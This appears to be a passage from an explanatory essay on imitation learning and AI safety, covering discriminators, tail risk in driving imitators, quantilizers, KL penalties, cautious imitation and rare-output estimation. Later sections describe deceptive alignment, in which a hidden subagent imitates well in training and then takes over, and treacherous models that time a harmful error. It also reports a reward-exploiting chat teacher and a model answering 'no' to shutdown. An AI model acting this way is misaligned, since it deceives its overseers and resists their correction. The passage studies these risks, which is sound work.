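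They object mainly that RAIL compares the learner's worst runs with the demonstrator's *average* behaviour, which ignores how risky the demonstrator is. Their own method compares the worst runs of each. This is the right comparison for a strict test of imitation, because a learner that crashes less often than its demonstrator is safer but also distinguishable from it.

To test tail risk more fairly, they added randomness to four tasks and measured performance in the worst 30% of runs. In CartPole, for example, one in five leftward pushes had a random strength of up to eight times the normal force. The table shows how far GAIL fell short of the demonstrator, averaged over ten training runs.

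| Task | Shortfall on average | Shortfall in the worst 30% |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 37 | 185 |
| Pendulum | 745 | 1,094 |
| Hopper | 668 | 677 |
| Walker | 1,109 | 1,099 |

On Hopper and Walker, GAIL was about as far behind the demonstrator in its worst runs as it was on average. On CartPole, its average score was close to the demonstrator's (296 against 333), but in its worst runs it scored only 109 against the demonstrator's 294. This may be because the randomness in CartPole affects how the pole moves, so the learner has to recover from it, while on Hopper and Walker it affects only the costs.

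Scores in the worst CartPole runs also varied a great deal between successive versions of the same learner. When Lacotte and colleagues kept only the best 10 of the last 100 versions on each measure, GAIL's average score rose from 296 to 326, while its score in the worst runs rose from 109 to 258. Choosing those versions required the true costs, which a discriminator doesn't provide. Lacotte and colleagues' own method scored 208 in the worst runs without this selection, and the corrected RAIL scored 163.

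None of these learners had matched its demonstrator exactly, because policies with equal occupancy measures have equal average costs. If the recorded state includes everything that affects the next step, an exact match would give equal tails too. But a learner that comes close may still have a much worse tail, since all of the remaining difference can fall in the worst runs. Lacotte and colleagues proved that if the occupancy measures are within δ of each other in Wasserstein distance, the gap between the averages of the worst share t of runs can be as large as

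δ / t

For the worst 30% this is about three times δ, and for the worst one in 10,000 it is 10,000 times δ.

### Highway drivers

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used GAIL to train a learner on recordings of human drivers. The recordings covered every car on two stretches of Californian highway for 45 minutes each. In each test, the learner controlled one car for ten seconds while the other cars repeated their recorded movements, except for emergency braking to avoid hitting the learner from behind. The researchers simulated each of 1,000 scenes 20 times.

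GAIL collided and left the road less often than behavioural cloning. Cloning predicted a driver's position better for about the first two seconds, but then its errors built up. The collision rates are hard to interpret because the recorded cars could not fully react to a learner that moved differently from the original driver. A hand-written controller designed never to collide crashed about as often as the best GAIL driver, so the simulator probably caused many of the crashes.

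Kuefler and colleagues also found two differences from human driving that a discriminator could have used. On straight roads, the GAIL driver kept alternating between small left and right turns, where a person would hold the wheel still. It also rarely took extreme actions, so it braked hard, at more than 3 metres per second squared, less often than people do. This second difference matters for safety because hard braking can prevent a crash in an emergency. Hard braking is rare in the recordings, so a learner can omit it and still resemble a human driver most of the time.

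Longer observation makes a GAIL driver easier to recognise. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on a simulated oval track, where the demonstrators were programs with four driving styles, including aggressive and passive. A GAIL driver that took over from one of these programs kept that program's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average of all four.

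### From one car to a hundred

Traffic simulators need many artificial drivers at once, and GAIL drivers trained alone did badly together. A small error by one car put its neighbours in situations they had not met in training, and the errors spread. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, instead trained the cars together under one shared policy, which controlled ten more cars every 200 rounds. In tests with 100 controlled cars, these drivers collided, braked hard and left the road less often than GAIL drivers trained alone.

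This system's discriminator judged one moment at a time, although the simulated drivers had a memory, so passing it would have been weak evidence of imitation. The researchers decided against a discriminator with memory because it tends to give very low scores at the start of a run, even when the car closely resembles a real driver, and the policy then learns little from it. Christiano had noted a similar difficulty with GANs.

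The cars still crashed, braked hard and left the road more than the researchers wanted, so Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues penalised these events directly in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019). They call their method *reward-augmented* imitation learning, also abbreviated RAIL. It relies on a list of bad events that people wrote, whereas risk-averse RAIL uses the discriminator to identify the worst runs.

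The learned policy was trained on 15 minutes of traffic from one of the two highways and tested on the following 30 minutes. In each test, it controlled 100 cars for 20 seconds. A car received a penalty R for a collision or for going more than 10 centimetres off the road, and half of R for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. In a second version, the penalty began to grow half a metre before the edge of the road, and at a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, so the learner got a warning before the event.

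Both versions reduced all three kinds of event. They also made the cars drive more like humans in ways the penalties did not cover, such as how often they changed lanes and how much time they left to the car in front. An extra goal could hardly have done this if the earlier learner had already matched people closely. The earlier learner's crashes are therefore evidence that training against the discriminator had stopped well short of imitation, and little evidence of what a true match would do.

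The penalty for hard braking shows why such lists are difficult to write. Hard braking is a sign that something has gone wrong, but drivers also brake hard to avoid a worse outcome. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that the method can still recover the demonstrator's behaviour if the demonstrator never does what the penalties forbid. But people do sometimes brake hard, so a learner that always avoided this penalty could not imitate them exactly.

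### Results split by difficulty

The self-driving car company Waymo has tested imitation on a much larger scale. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) used data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They combined behavioural cloning with MGAIL, a version of GAIL that uses the simulator to calculate how each action affects later states. Over the whole data set, the best policy performed about as well as the demonstrator.

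Bronstein and colleagues warned that such an average can hide poor performance in rare, difficult situations. To find these, they trained a classifier to predict which scenes could lead to a realistic collision or close call. They also wrote that any imitation model used to plan a car's movements needs additional safeguards, including collision prevention.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used a classifier of this kind to sort about four million ten-second scenes by difficulty. They counted a run as a failure if the car hit another vehicle or left the road. Behavioural cloning and MGAIL did well in easy scenes, but both failed considerably more often as scenes became harder.

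To address this, they combined cloning with a simple reward that falls when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The policy learns mostly from human driving in common situations and mostly from the reward in unusual ones, where there is little human driving to copy. In the hardest 1% of scenes, this reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. The failure rate also varied less across difficulty levels, with a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.78 for MGAIL and 1.29 for cloning.

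Imitation still contributed to safety. A policy trained on the reward alone failed more often than the combined one and swerved and accelerated abruptly. Lu and colleagues also found that cloning did much worse when trained only on the hardest 1% of scenes than on the hardest 10% or all of them, because it needs a lot of data to learn what drivers want. The combined method still worked well when trained on the hardest 1%.

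A discriminator's ability to recognise these drivers depends on the scenes it is given. Suppose a learner matched a faultless human driver except that it failed in all of the hardest 1% of scenes. A discriminator given only those scenes would be right every time, but over the whole data set it would do little better than chance. Waymo's learners failed in far fewer of the hardest scenes than that, but closely matching human drivers over all scenes is still weak evidence of matching them in the hardest ones.

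### When the match is exact

A better discriminator could probably have recognised the learners in each of these experiments. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, a theoretical paper, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) instead assume that several learners have matched their demonstrators' states and actions exactly, so that no discriminator given those states and actions can do better than chance. They ask how these learners would fare against someone who behaves differently.

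Their demonstrators are in a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that none of them can gain by changing behaviour while the others stay the same. Often a demonstrator would lose by changing because of how the others would respond. For example, drivers may never force their way into a queue because the others would close the gap. Recordings of the queue then never include anyone closing a gap. A learner can match the recordings perfectly and still let in anyone who pushes, so a driver who notices this can push in every time.

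Bergerault and colleagues measure this weakness by how much one player can gain by deviating from what the learners do. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and are discounted by a factor γ at each step, no player can gain more than 2/(1 − γ). They adapt an earlier proof to show that even after an exact match, the possible gain can be on the order of this maximum. This is because the data contain nothing about how to act in situations the demonstrators never visit, and an opponent can deliberately create those situations.

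The problem disappears if the demonstrators visit every possible state, because learners that exactly match their states and actions must then behave as they do everywhere. This requires a discriminator that receives actions as well as states. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which two cooperating demonstrators earn an average of ⅔ per step. Another pair of policies visits each state exactly as often but earns −1 per step. A discriminator that receives only states can't distinguish the two pairs. Waymo's MGAIL discriminator also received only states, although a car's state describes much more of its behaviour than a state in this game does.

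For learners that match only approximately, there is a useful guarantee in one special case, where each demonstrator's behaviour is the best choice whatever the other players do. If n learners imitate such demonstrators, and the probabilities of each learner's actions differ from its demonstrator's by a total of at most ε on average, no player can gain more than

2nε / (1 − γ)²

by deviating. With two players, an ε of 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this limits the gain to 4, when the most anyone could gain is 20. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400 and the most anyone could gain is 200, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Driving does not fit the special case anyway, because whether a driver should pull out depends on whether the others will brake.

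## What would a test need in order to cover rare outputs?

A machine that passes the test can still produce catastrophic outputs at the human's rate plus a margin ε, which is usually far larger than the human's rate. Researchers have worked on four ways to address this. One limits the machine's rate to a multiple of the human's, and another has the machine ask the human whenever it is unsure. The other two change only how the machine is tested, either by searching for inputs that cause failures or by estimating probabilities too small to measure by sampling.

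### A limit that multiplies instead of adding

Suppose the machine never produces any output more than K times as often as the human does, so that M(x) ≤ K·H(x) for every output x. Adding this up over the set B of catastrophic outputs gives

M(B) = Σ M(x) ≤ K Σ H(x) = K·H(B)

If the human produces an output in B once in a billion uses and K is 10, the machine does so at most once in 100 million uses. An additive margin of 1% would allow about once in 100 uses, which is a million times as often. The machine's average harm per use is also at most K times the human's, even if a few terrible outputs cause nearly all of it.

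This condition is much harder to meet than the additive one. It fails for every K if the machine ever does something the human never does, so it rules out Christiano's robot that stacks blocks slowly but reliably. The factors also multiply over a series of decisions. If K is 1.01 for each decision, the limit on the machine's rate after 1,000 decisions is about 21,000 times the human's rate.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, has this property by design. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they should serve some goal, then picks at random from the top share q. If q is 10%, the actions in the top tenth become ten times as likely and all others drop to zero, so K is 10, and in general K is 1/q. The same arithmetic applies to Armstrong's boxed adviser, where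 the AI is compared only with the one emulation in a thousand that succeeded.

A simple way to get the same limit is to collect ten answers from the human and use the best. An answer x can be chosen only if it is among the ten, which has a probability of at most 10·H(x). But this takes ten human answers for every one the system gives. To save that labour, designers would draw the ten from a learned imitator, and the limit would then be ten times the *imitator's* rate of harm. An imitator that produces a harmful output once in 10,000 uses could produce one once in 1,000 after the selection, even if the human never would.

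MIRI adds that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested them on three games with flawed scores. In Hopper, for instance, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. Carey ranked recordings of human play by the flawed score and trained programs to copy the highest-scoring ones. In all three games, these programs did better at the true goal than a program trained to maximise the flawed score.

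The quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation. In Hopper, the one that copied the top 1% of recordings, about 38 of 3,835, clearly beat plain imitation, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those was Video Pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the programs had only samples of human play, not the full distribution, and only approximated a true quantilizer.

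### Why samples cannot certify the limit

Suppose testers want to confirm that K is at most 10 for a catastrophe that the human causes once in a billion uses. They would need three billion human outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the catastrophe even once. They would also need about 300 million machine outputs without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the machine's rate is below one in 100 million. These samples would test only one kind of catastrophe, but the condition covers every possible set of outputs. Essays almost never repeat word for word, so nobody can estimate the ratio M(x)/H(x) for them by counting.

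A discriminator can help if the scoring changes. Let it gain 1 point for flagging a machine output and lose K points for flagging a human one. If it flags the set F, its average score is M(F) − K·H(F), which is never positive if the limit holds. If training ends with no discriminator in some class able to average more than ε, and the class includes one that flags exactly B, then

M(B) ≤ K·H(B) + ε

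The long odds make the discriminator focus on outputs that the machine produces far more often than humans do. But the additive margin returns, and it is as hard to shrink as before.

### Staying close to an imitator

Many language models are trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from a base model trained to predict human text. The penalty uses the direction KL(M‖base), which is infinite if the system produces any output to which the base model assigns zero probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty may not keep the system's behavior close to human behavior.

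Suppose the base model is the earlier generator, which copies the human H except for one harmful output in 10,000 uses, and the final system M copies the base model exactly. Then KL(M‖base) is zero, and KL(H‖base), which training on human text reduces, is only about 0.0001. But KL(M‖H) is infinite, because M sometimes produces an output that H never does.

Better imitation does not easily solve this. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every program that might describe the human and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If this addition takes 20 bits to write, the longer program has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the shorter one's weight. Both programs have made the same predictions so far,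 so the data cannot lower this ratio. Once the event happens, a system can follow the reward-seeking program from then on with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, which is extremely slow.

Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the human. With a limit of 1%, a reward-seeking system moves 1% of its probability onto the actions with the highest reward. If these are catastrophic, the system takes them up to once in 100 uses, however rarely the human would.

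Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played a teacher in a chat and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half marks. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. With 10 nats, it was moderately successful at the same strategy. A budget of 10 nats permits behaviour that the base model shows in about one conversation in 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. The experiment shows a system using its budget once to switch to a simple pattern that people rarely show, though the result is bad rather than catastrophic and does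 not confirm the whole theory.

### Asking when models of the human disagree

The harmful output gets through because the imitator gives some probability to things it cannot rule out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, have the system ask the human in such cases. It keeps a large set of models of the human, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts the human well. For every decision it does the following:

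1. Go down the list of models from the heaviest, and stop when the next model's weight is less than a fraction α of the combined weight of the list up to and including it. The models before that point are the plausible ones.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the human to choose.

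If one plausible model predicts that the human says "yes" 70% of the time and another predicts 60%, the system says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. It asks the human in the other 10% of cases. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the system never chooses an action by itself more often than the human would. Asking the human adds at most the human's own rate of choosing that action, so K is at most 2 for a single decision.

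Over many decisions these doublings could compound, and the theorem on unlikely events gives a limit that grows more slowly in the long run. Let P be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the human made every decision. Let A be the number of possible actions and w the weight that the true model has at the start. With

S = t² A (24/w + 12) / α³ and R = S / (27P)

the probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true model stays plausible throughout, is at most

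S / ( ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3)) )³

This limit goes to zero as P does, so events that are unlikely enough for the human remain unlikely for the imitator. But it shrinks slowly, because its denominator grows only with the logarithm of 1/P. With two actions, w at 1%, α at 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the limit falls below 1 only if P is smaller than about 10 to the power of −7 million, so it doesn't constrain the imitator's probability of causing a catastrophe that the human has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing.

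The theorem also has its own additive margin, because the true model can drop off the plausible list with probability up to α/w, here 1%, and nothing limits the harm if it does. Designers can shrink this margin by lowering α, but then the system treats more models as plausible and asks more often.

The guarantee limits the expected sum of the *cubes* of the probabilities of asking a question to at most A(24/w + 12)/α³. The system must therefore ask less and less often, but it might never stop asking. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, yet the system would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

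In a toy example, the results were far better than the theory requires. A simulated travel agent chose restaurant features for three clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

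The results assume that the set of models includes the true model of the human, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic, and that designers can estimate that model's weight well enough to choose α. The results also assume that an action has the same effects whether the human or the imitator takes it.

A discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the result, was mostly about how many questions the system would have to ask. Commenters worried about treacherous models, which predict the human correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do the most damage. One commenter described a case with N models and N decisions in which the false models all predict the same catastrophic action exactly once. The system can't predict when this will happen, so it has to ask about every decision. The number of questions then grows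 as 1/w, and the commenter thought w might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

The reply was that this case is far-fetched, because most false models would make mistakes early and lose their weight. What matters afterwards is how the true model's weight compares with that of the treacherous ones. Another commenter sketched a method for simple cases that needs roughly

log₂(1/b) + b/w

questions, where b is the total weight of the treacherous models. If b is 0.001 and w is 0.00001, that is about 110. The first commenter accepted the formula but thought b/w could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The commenter also objected that practical training tends to find one good network, so running many models side by side would be expensive, and asked whether it would be safe if many systems stopped to wait for humans at once.

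The same cautious imitator would fix the KL penalty. Since it never gives an action more probability than the human does, a system's KL divergence from the human is no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues summarise the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained networks might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to endorse that approach where a catastrophe is possible.

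### Searching for inputs that cause failure

Testers can search for dangerous inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up. A search program can start from an arbitrary prompt and repeatedly swap words, using the network's gradients to find swaps that make the unwanted output more likely. Developers then add the prompts it finds to the training data, which is called *adversarial training*. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe this as the most common remedy for rare failures, but note that training against one search method generally gives poor protection against others.

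A search that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that the search may find prompts nobody would type. It may also miss real failures because it looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a poor solution, so finding no failures doesn't guarantee that there are none. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces one particular number is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. A search would fail to find the secret triggers in Srivastava's constructions for a similar reason.

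In Christiano's game, one could search for questions where Eva is most confident that Arthur gave the answer. That would focus the human's limited time on the most likely problems, but it would find only differences that Eva has already learned to recognise.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A search can also help measure how rare a failure is. In *importance sampling*, testers draw inputs from a distribution that favours failures, then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose a failure occurs on one input in a million, and a search-guided distribution makes such inputs 100,000 times as common. Among 1,000 inputs, about 100 will fail. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimate is (100/100,000)/1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

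Wu and Hilton compared such methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular target token was the model's most likely next token. The inputs were random and of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about four billion inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

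"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" also tests methods that estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. The best of these, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the network's internal activity just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial records that would produce the target token.

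Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by this recombination method. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely more accurate than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that use internal activity, because those methods might work where search fails. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure, which would make the failure rarer even if no one had found an example of it.

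Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, are less positive about importance sampling because, for the rarest targets, it often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many records of the model's internal activity, keeps the ones closest to producing the target output, makes random variations of them and repeats. If each of nine rounds keeps a tenth of the records, the final group represents a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the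 two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error when the output would be catastrophic.

All this work concerns single tokens from tiny models. Jones and colleagues forecast whole behaviours of Anthropic's Claude models. They start from each question's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour. The highest p rises with the number of questions, and each tenfold increase in questions multiplies −ln p for that highest value by about the same factor. They fit this pattern to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

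For example, suppose that the most dangerous question in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 questions and 4.1 at 100,000. The forecast for 100,000 questions is therefore a p of about 1.7%, although no question in the test had a p close to that.

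In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the settings for the single most dangerous question, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the questions did so in 72%. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

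The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of the scale of real use. They also assume that the questions in use resemble those in the test and that the danger rises gradually from question to question. If a model behaves perfectly except on one secret phrase, its behavior on the ten most dangerous ordinary questions doesn't reveal the exception.

### How much still depends on a discriminator

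Choosing the best of ten real human answers doesn't require a discriminator, and neither does asking the human when models disagree. The first method instead requires a large supply of human answers, and the second requires a set of models that includes an accurate one. Designers would still need a discriminator to check the factor K of a system built another way.

Search and estimation need a program that recognises the failure, but the program does not have to distinguish model outputs from human ones. Wu and Hilton suggest, for instance, that "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 finds a bug when prompted to look for one. Such a program needs no human demonstrations, and it can catch harms that humans also commit, which Eva is not trained to flag.

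A harm classifier's mistakes matter more as harmful outputs get rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, the estimated rate of harmful outputs will be about one in a million whether the true rate is one in a billion or zero. Like a discriminator, it will also miss any harm it cannot recognise.

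## Is a system that passes for human therefore safe?

Suppose none of the earlier difficulties arose, and a machine's outputs had exactly the same distribution as a person's in every situation it encountered. Its safety would then depend on how safe the person is and on whether a machine in that person's place would have the same effects.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be easy to distinguish from a human, so training a system to be more human-like also makes this outcome less likely. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible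 rather than human-like. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators.

Christiano drew a similar contrast in a later forum discussion, where he wrote that an imitator won't deliberately produce actions that the demonstrator wouldn't. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may lead the model to find creative and harmful ways of earning reward. His claim about imitators covers only deliberate actions, since an imitator can still do harm by mistake. Christiano also doubted that other people preferred imitation for this reason. He thought they expected reward training to make hidden goals and poor generalisation more likely. They cited a reward-trained model that answered "no" when asked whether it wanted to be shut down, but this evidence did not persuade him.

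Extinction is also a much narrower worry than the catastrophes in earlier sections. People misplace decimal points and crash cars, so a perfect imitator would too. A takeover as a whole would be easy to distinguish from human behaviour, but a discriminator that judges single outputs in advance might not flag the first few steps.

### Well-timed errors inside an imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments. Four of them (Attention Director, Simplicity of Optimality, Character Destiny and Rational Subroutine) are about an imitator that comes to plan or act like a powerful goal-seeker. The other two, Cartesian Demon and Deceptive Alignment, are closer to the problem of rare outputs because they describe a system that imitates well until an error would do the most damage.

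The Cartesian Demon argument comes from a 2016 post by Christiano:

1. To predict people well, an imitator has to consider many models of the world. It keeps the ones that match its data so far.
2. One such model describes intelligent beings, in some other world, who broadcast data at random. They hope that a predictor somewhere is trying to match exactly those data.
3. By luck, one of their broadcasts matches the record of human behaviour.
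4. An imitator that takes this model seriously will also copy what comes next in the broadcast. At a critical moment, the beings can insert an action that no human would take, such as one that helps to build an AI that serves them.

Cohen and Hutter accept that this model is coherent but consider it very implausible. The beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth exploiting. A model without the beings, in which the data simply come from a random world worth exploiting, is simpler and fits the data equally well, so an imitator that favours simplicity should prefer it. They add that anyone who finds the version with the beings simpler ought to believe that a demon has been feeding them a lifetime of observations. They also note that Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

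This reply lowers the model's weight but not to zero. If an ideal imitator halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, and the beings take 10 extra bits to describe, the demon would have about a thousandth of the simpler model's weight. With 30 extra bits, it would have about a billionth. Cohen and Hutter argue that the gap is large but do not estimate it.

Passing more tests wouldn't reduce the demon's share, for the same reason that it wouldn't help with the reward-seeking programs Cohen, Bengio and colleagues analysed. A system that only imitates would follow the demon no more often than that share implies, but reinforcement learning could actively train the system towards the unlikely behaviour.

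The Deceptive Alignment argument goes back to a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It supposes that a neural network comes to contain a *subagent*, a part that pursues its own goal. During training, the subagent lets the network imitate people accurately, so training leaves the subagent unchanged. Once the network is in use, the subagent takes over and acts on its goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, so they had to adapt the argument to imitation before answering it.

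They argue that to follow this strategy, such a subagent must believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training can alter it, and that its outputs will later affect the world. But in training it has never seen its outputs affect anything outside the network's own calculation. A subagent that considers only that calculation can do its job equally well with a simpler view of the world, and has no reason to wait for a later opportunity.

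Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could survive training. As long as it behaves well, it only approves an answer that another part of the network has worked out, and "a rock could do that". Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to make the human's actual action more likely, so training should gradually replace the subagent with a fixed "yes". Choosing whether to approve gives the subagent far too little control to stop this. If the same parameters both work out the answer and run the subagent, the subagent should fade from lack of use, just as a network that learned to recognise both pictures and music would get worse at music if its trainers stopped supplying any. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and nobody knows exactly how future systems will work.

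### A proof of alignment from a strong Turing test

One forum essay argues that an AI that passes a strong enough Turing test must be aligned. In its version of the test, every person has a machine copy that no detector can distinguish from the original by its outputs. The detector may combine people and machines and use up to 10³⁵ computing operations. It may also compare many copies of both the person and the machine over a year of life, in states from sleepy to slightly drunk.

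The essay counts an AI system as aligned if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as human government would. In its thought experiment, machine copies replace everyone on Earth one at a time, beginning with presidents and prime ministers. If a replacement noticeably changed the world's future, the rest of the world would be a detector that had distinguished the copy from the original. By assumption, no detector can do this, so no replacement noticeably changes the future. A second version sets a higher standard by starting with the best possible team of up to 10 billion people, judged by any chosen measure of success, and replacing its members in the same way.

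The proof needs extremely accurate copies. If each replacement can change the probability of an outcome by up to ε, then N replacements can change it by up to Nε. To keep the total change below 1% for 8 billion people, ε must be below about one in 800 billion. The essay concedes that a detector the size of the world stretches the idea of a Turing test, and suggests that a local check around each person would work almost as well. A local check would be far easier to run, but it could not measure differences anywhere near as small as one in 800 billion.

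The essay's first version of alignment is also modest, since an AI government that reproduced the present one exactly would satisfy it and still start wars as often as people do.

### The human as the standard

A perfect copy of a person also copies what the person does under stress. Demonstrators produce most of their data on ordinary days, and this data is weak evidence of how they would act in a war or with unlimited power. In a forum discussion about imitators, one participant suggested that an imitator might panic, as a person might, if it realised that its childhood memories were invented or that the staff it managed were imitators too. It might also come to want to reshape the world according to its ideals.

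The participant defending imitation replied that one should ask what the real people would do if they had to choose the next action themselves. If the demonstrators were well-adjusted, the participant did not expect everyone to end up dead, however strange the situation became. But no real person has ever discovered that they are a copy, so the training data contain no examples of how people react. The imitator would have to guess, and a discriminator trained on human records would have no real reaction to compare the guess with.

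The choice of person also matters. In the 2016 thread under Houshalter's proposal, the discussion turned to an AI that imitates Hitler. Houshalter answered that the designers could choose a good person, or themselves, but thought that even an imitation of Hitler would be safe in a box. Hitler was a skilled speaker in the right place at the right time, Houshalter argued, but could not hack a brain or design a self-replicating machine. Houshalter compared asking the AI a question to writing Hitler a letter and reading the reply. Another commenter objected that Hitler had taken power in Germany within 13 years using only human abilities, and would not have to leave the box to give orders.

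Both commenters had a point, because they were imagining different jobs for the AI. A system that imitates a human can do little harm by answering one letter, but a great deal by directing a government. The test is the same for both jobs, so a perfect imitator of Hitler would pass it in either case.

A similar problem arises when the demonstrators are a large group. Suppose one person in 10,000 would steal from an account if given the password. A system that picks a random member of the group and behaves like that person for a day will steal on one day in 10,000, and it will pass the test because people in the group steal at the same rate. A proposal in the forum discussion was to label each household's data with its own number so that the operators could choose whom the system imitates, but they would still have to know which households were trustworthy.

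Much of what makes people safe also comes from limits that a machine may not share. A person works in one place at a time, gets tired, fears prison, and usually needs other people's help to do anything on a large scale. A pharmacist who makes one fatal error per 10 million prescriptions and fills 50,000 a year has about an 82% chance of never making such an error in a 40-year career. Copies of this pharmacist that together fill a billion prescriptions a year would make about 100 fatal errors annually.

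Equally careful human pharmacists would make as many errors with the same billion prescriptions. However, the copies' errors would be related. If a new label is confusing, every copy may misread it on the same morning, whereas different people would read it differently and some would warn the others. Copies of a humanlike system running at machine speed could also attempt things that no single person has time for. Cohen and Hutter's premise that no human has taken over the world holds partly because of these human limits, since some people have certainly tried to conquer as much of it as they could.

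### Recent Turing tests

Actual tests are much easier to pass than the ideal one. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which one was the person. The study had 284 participants and 1,023 games, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

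Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when its prompt told it to adopt a human-like persona, and in 36% without the persona. They chose LLaMa, given the same persona prompt, in 56% of games, which is not significantly different from chance. They chose ELIZA in 23% and GPT-4o in 21%.

GPT-4.5 fails by the standard of the safety proposals because judges took it for the human in 73% of games. They would pick a perfect imitator half the time, since they could only guess. The higher rate means that GPT-4.5 differed from people in a way that judges mistook for a sign of humanity. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time, and a trained discriminator could learn to do this from examples.

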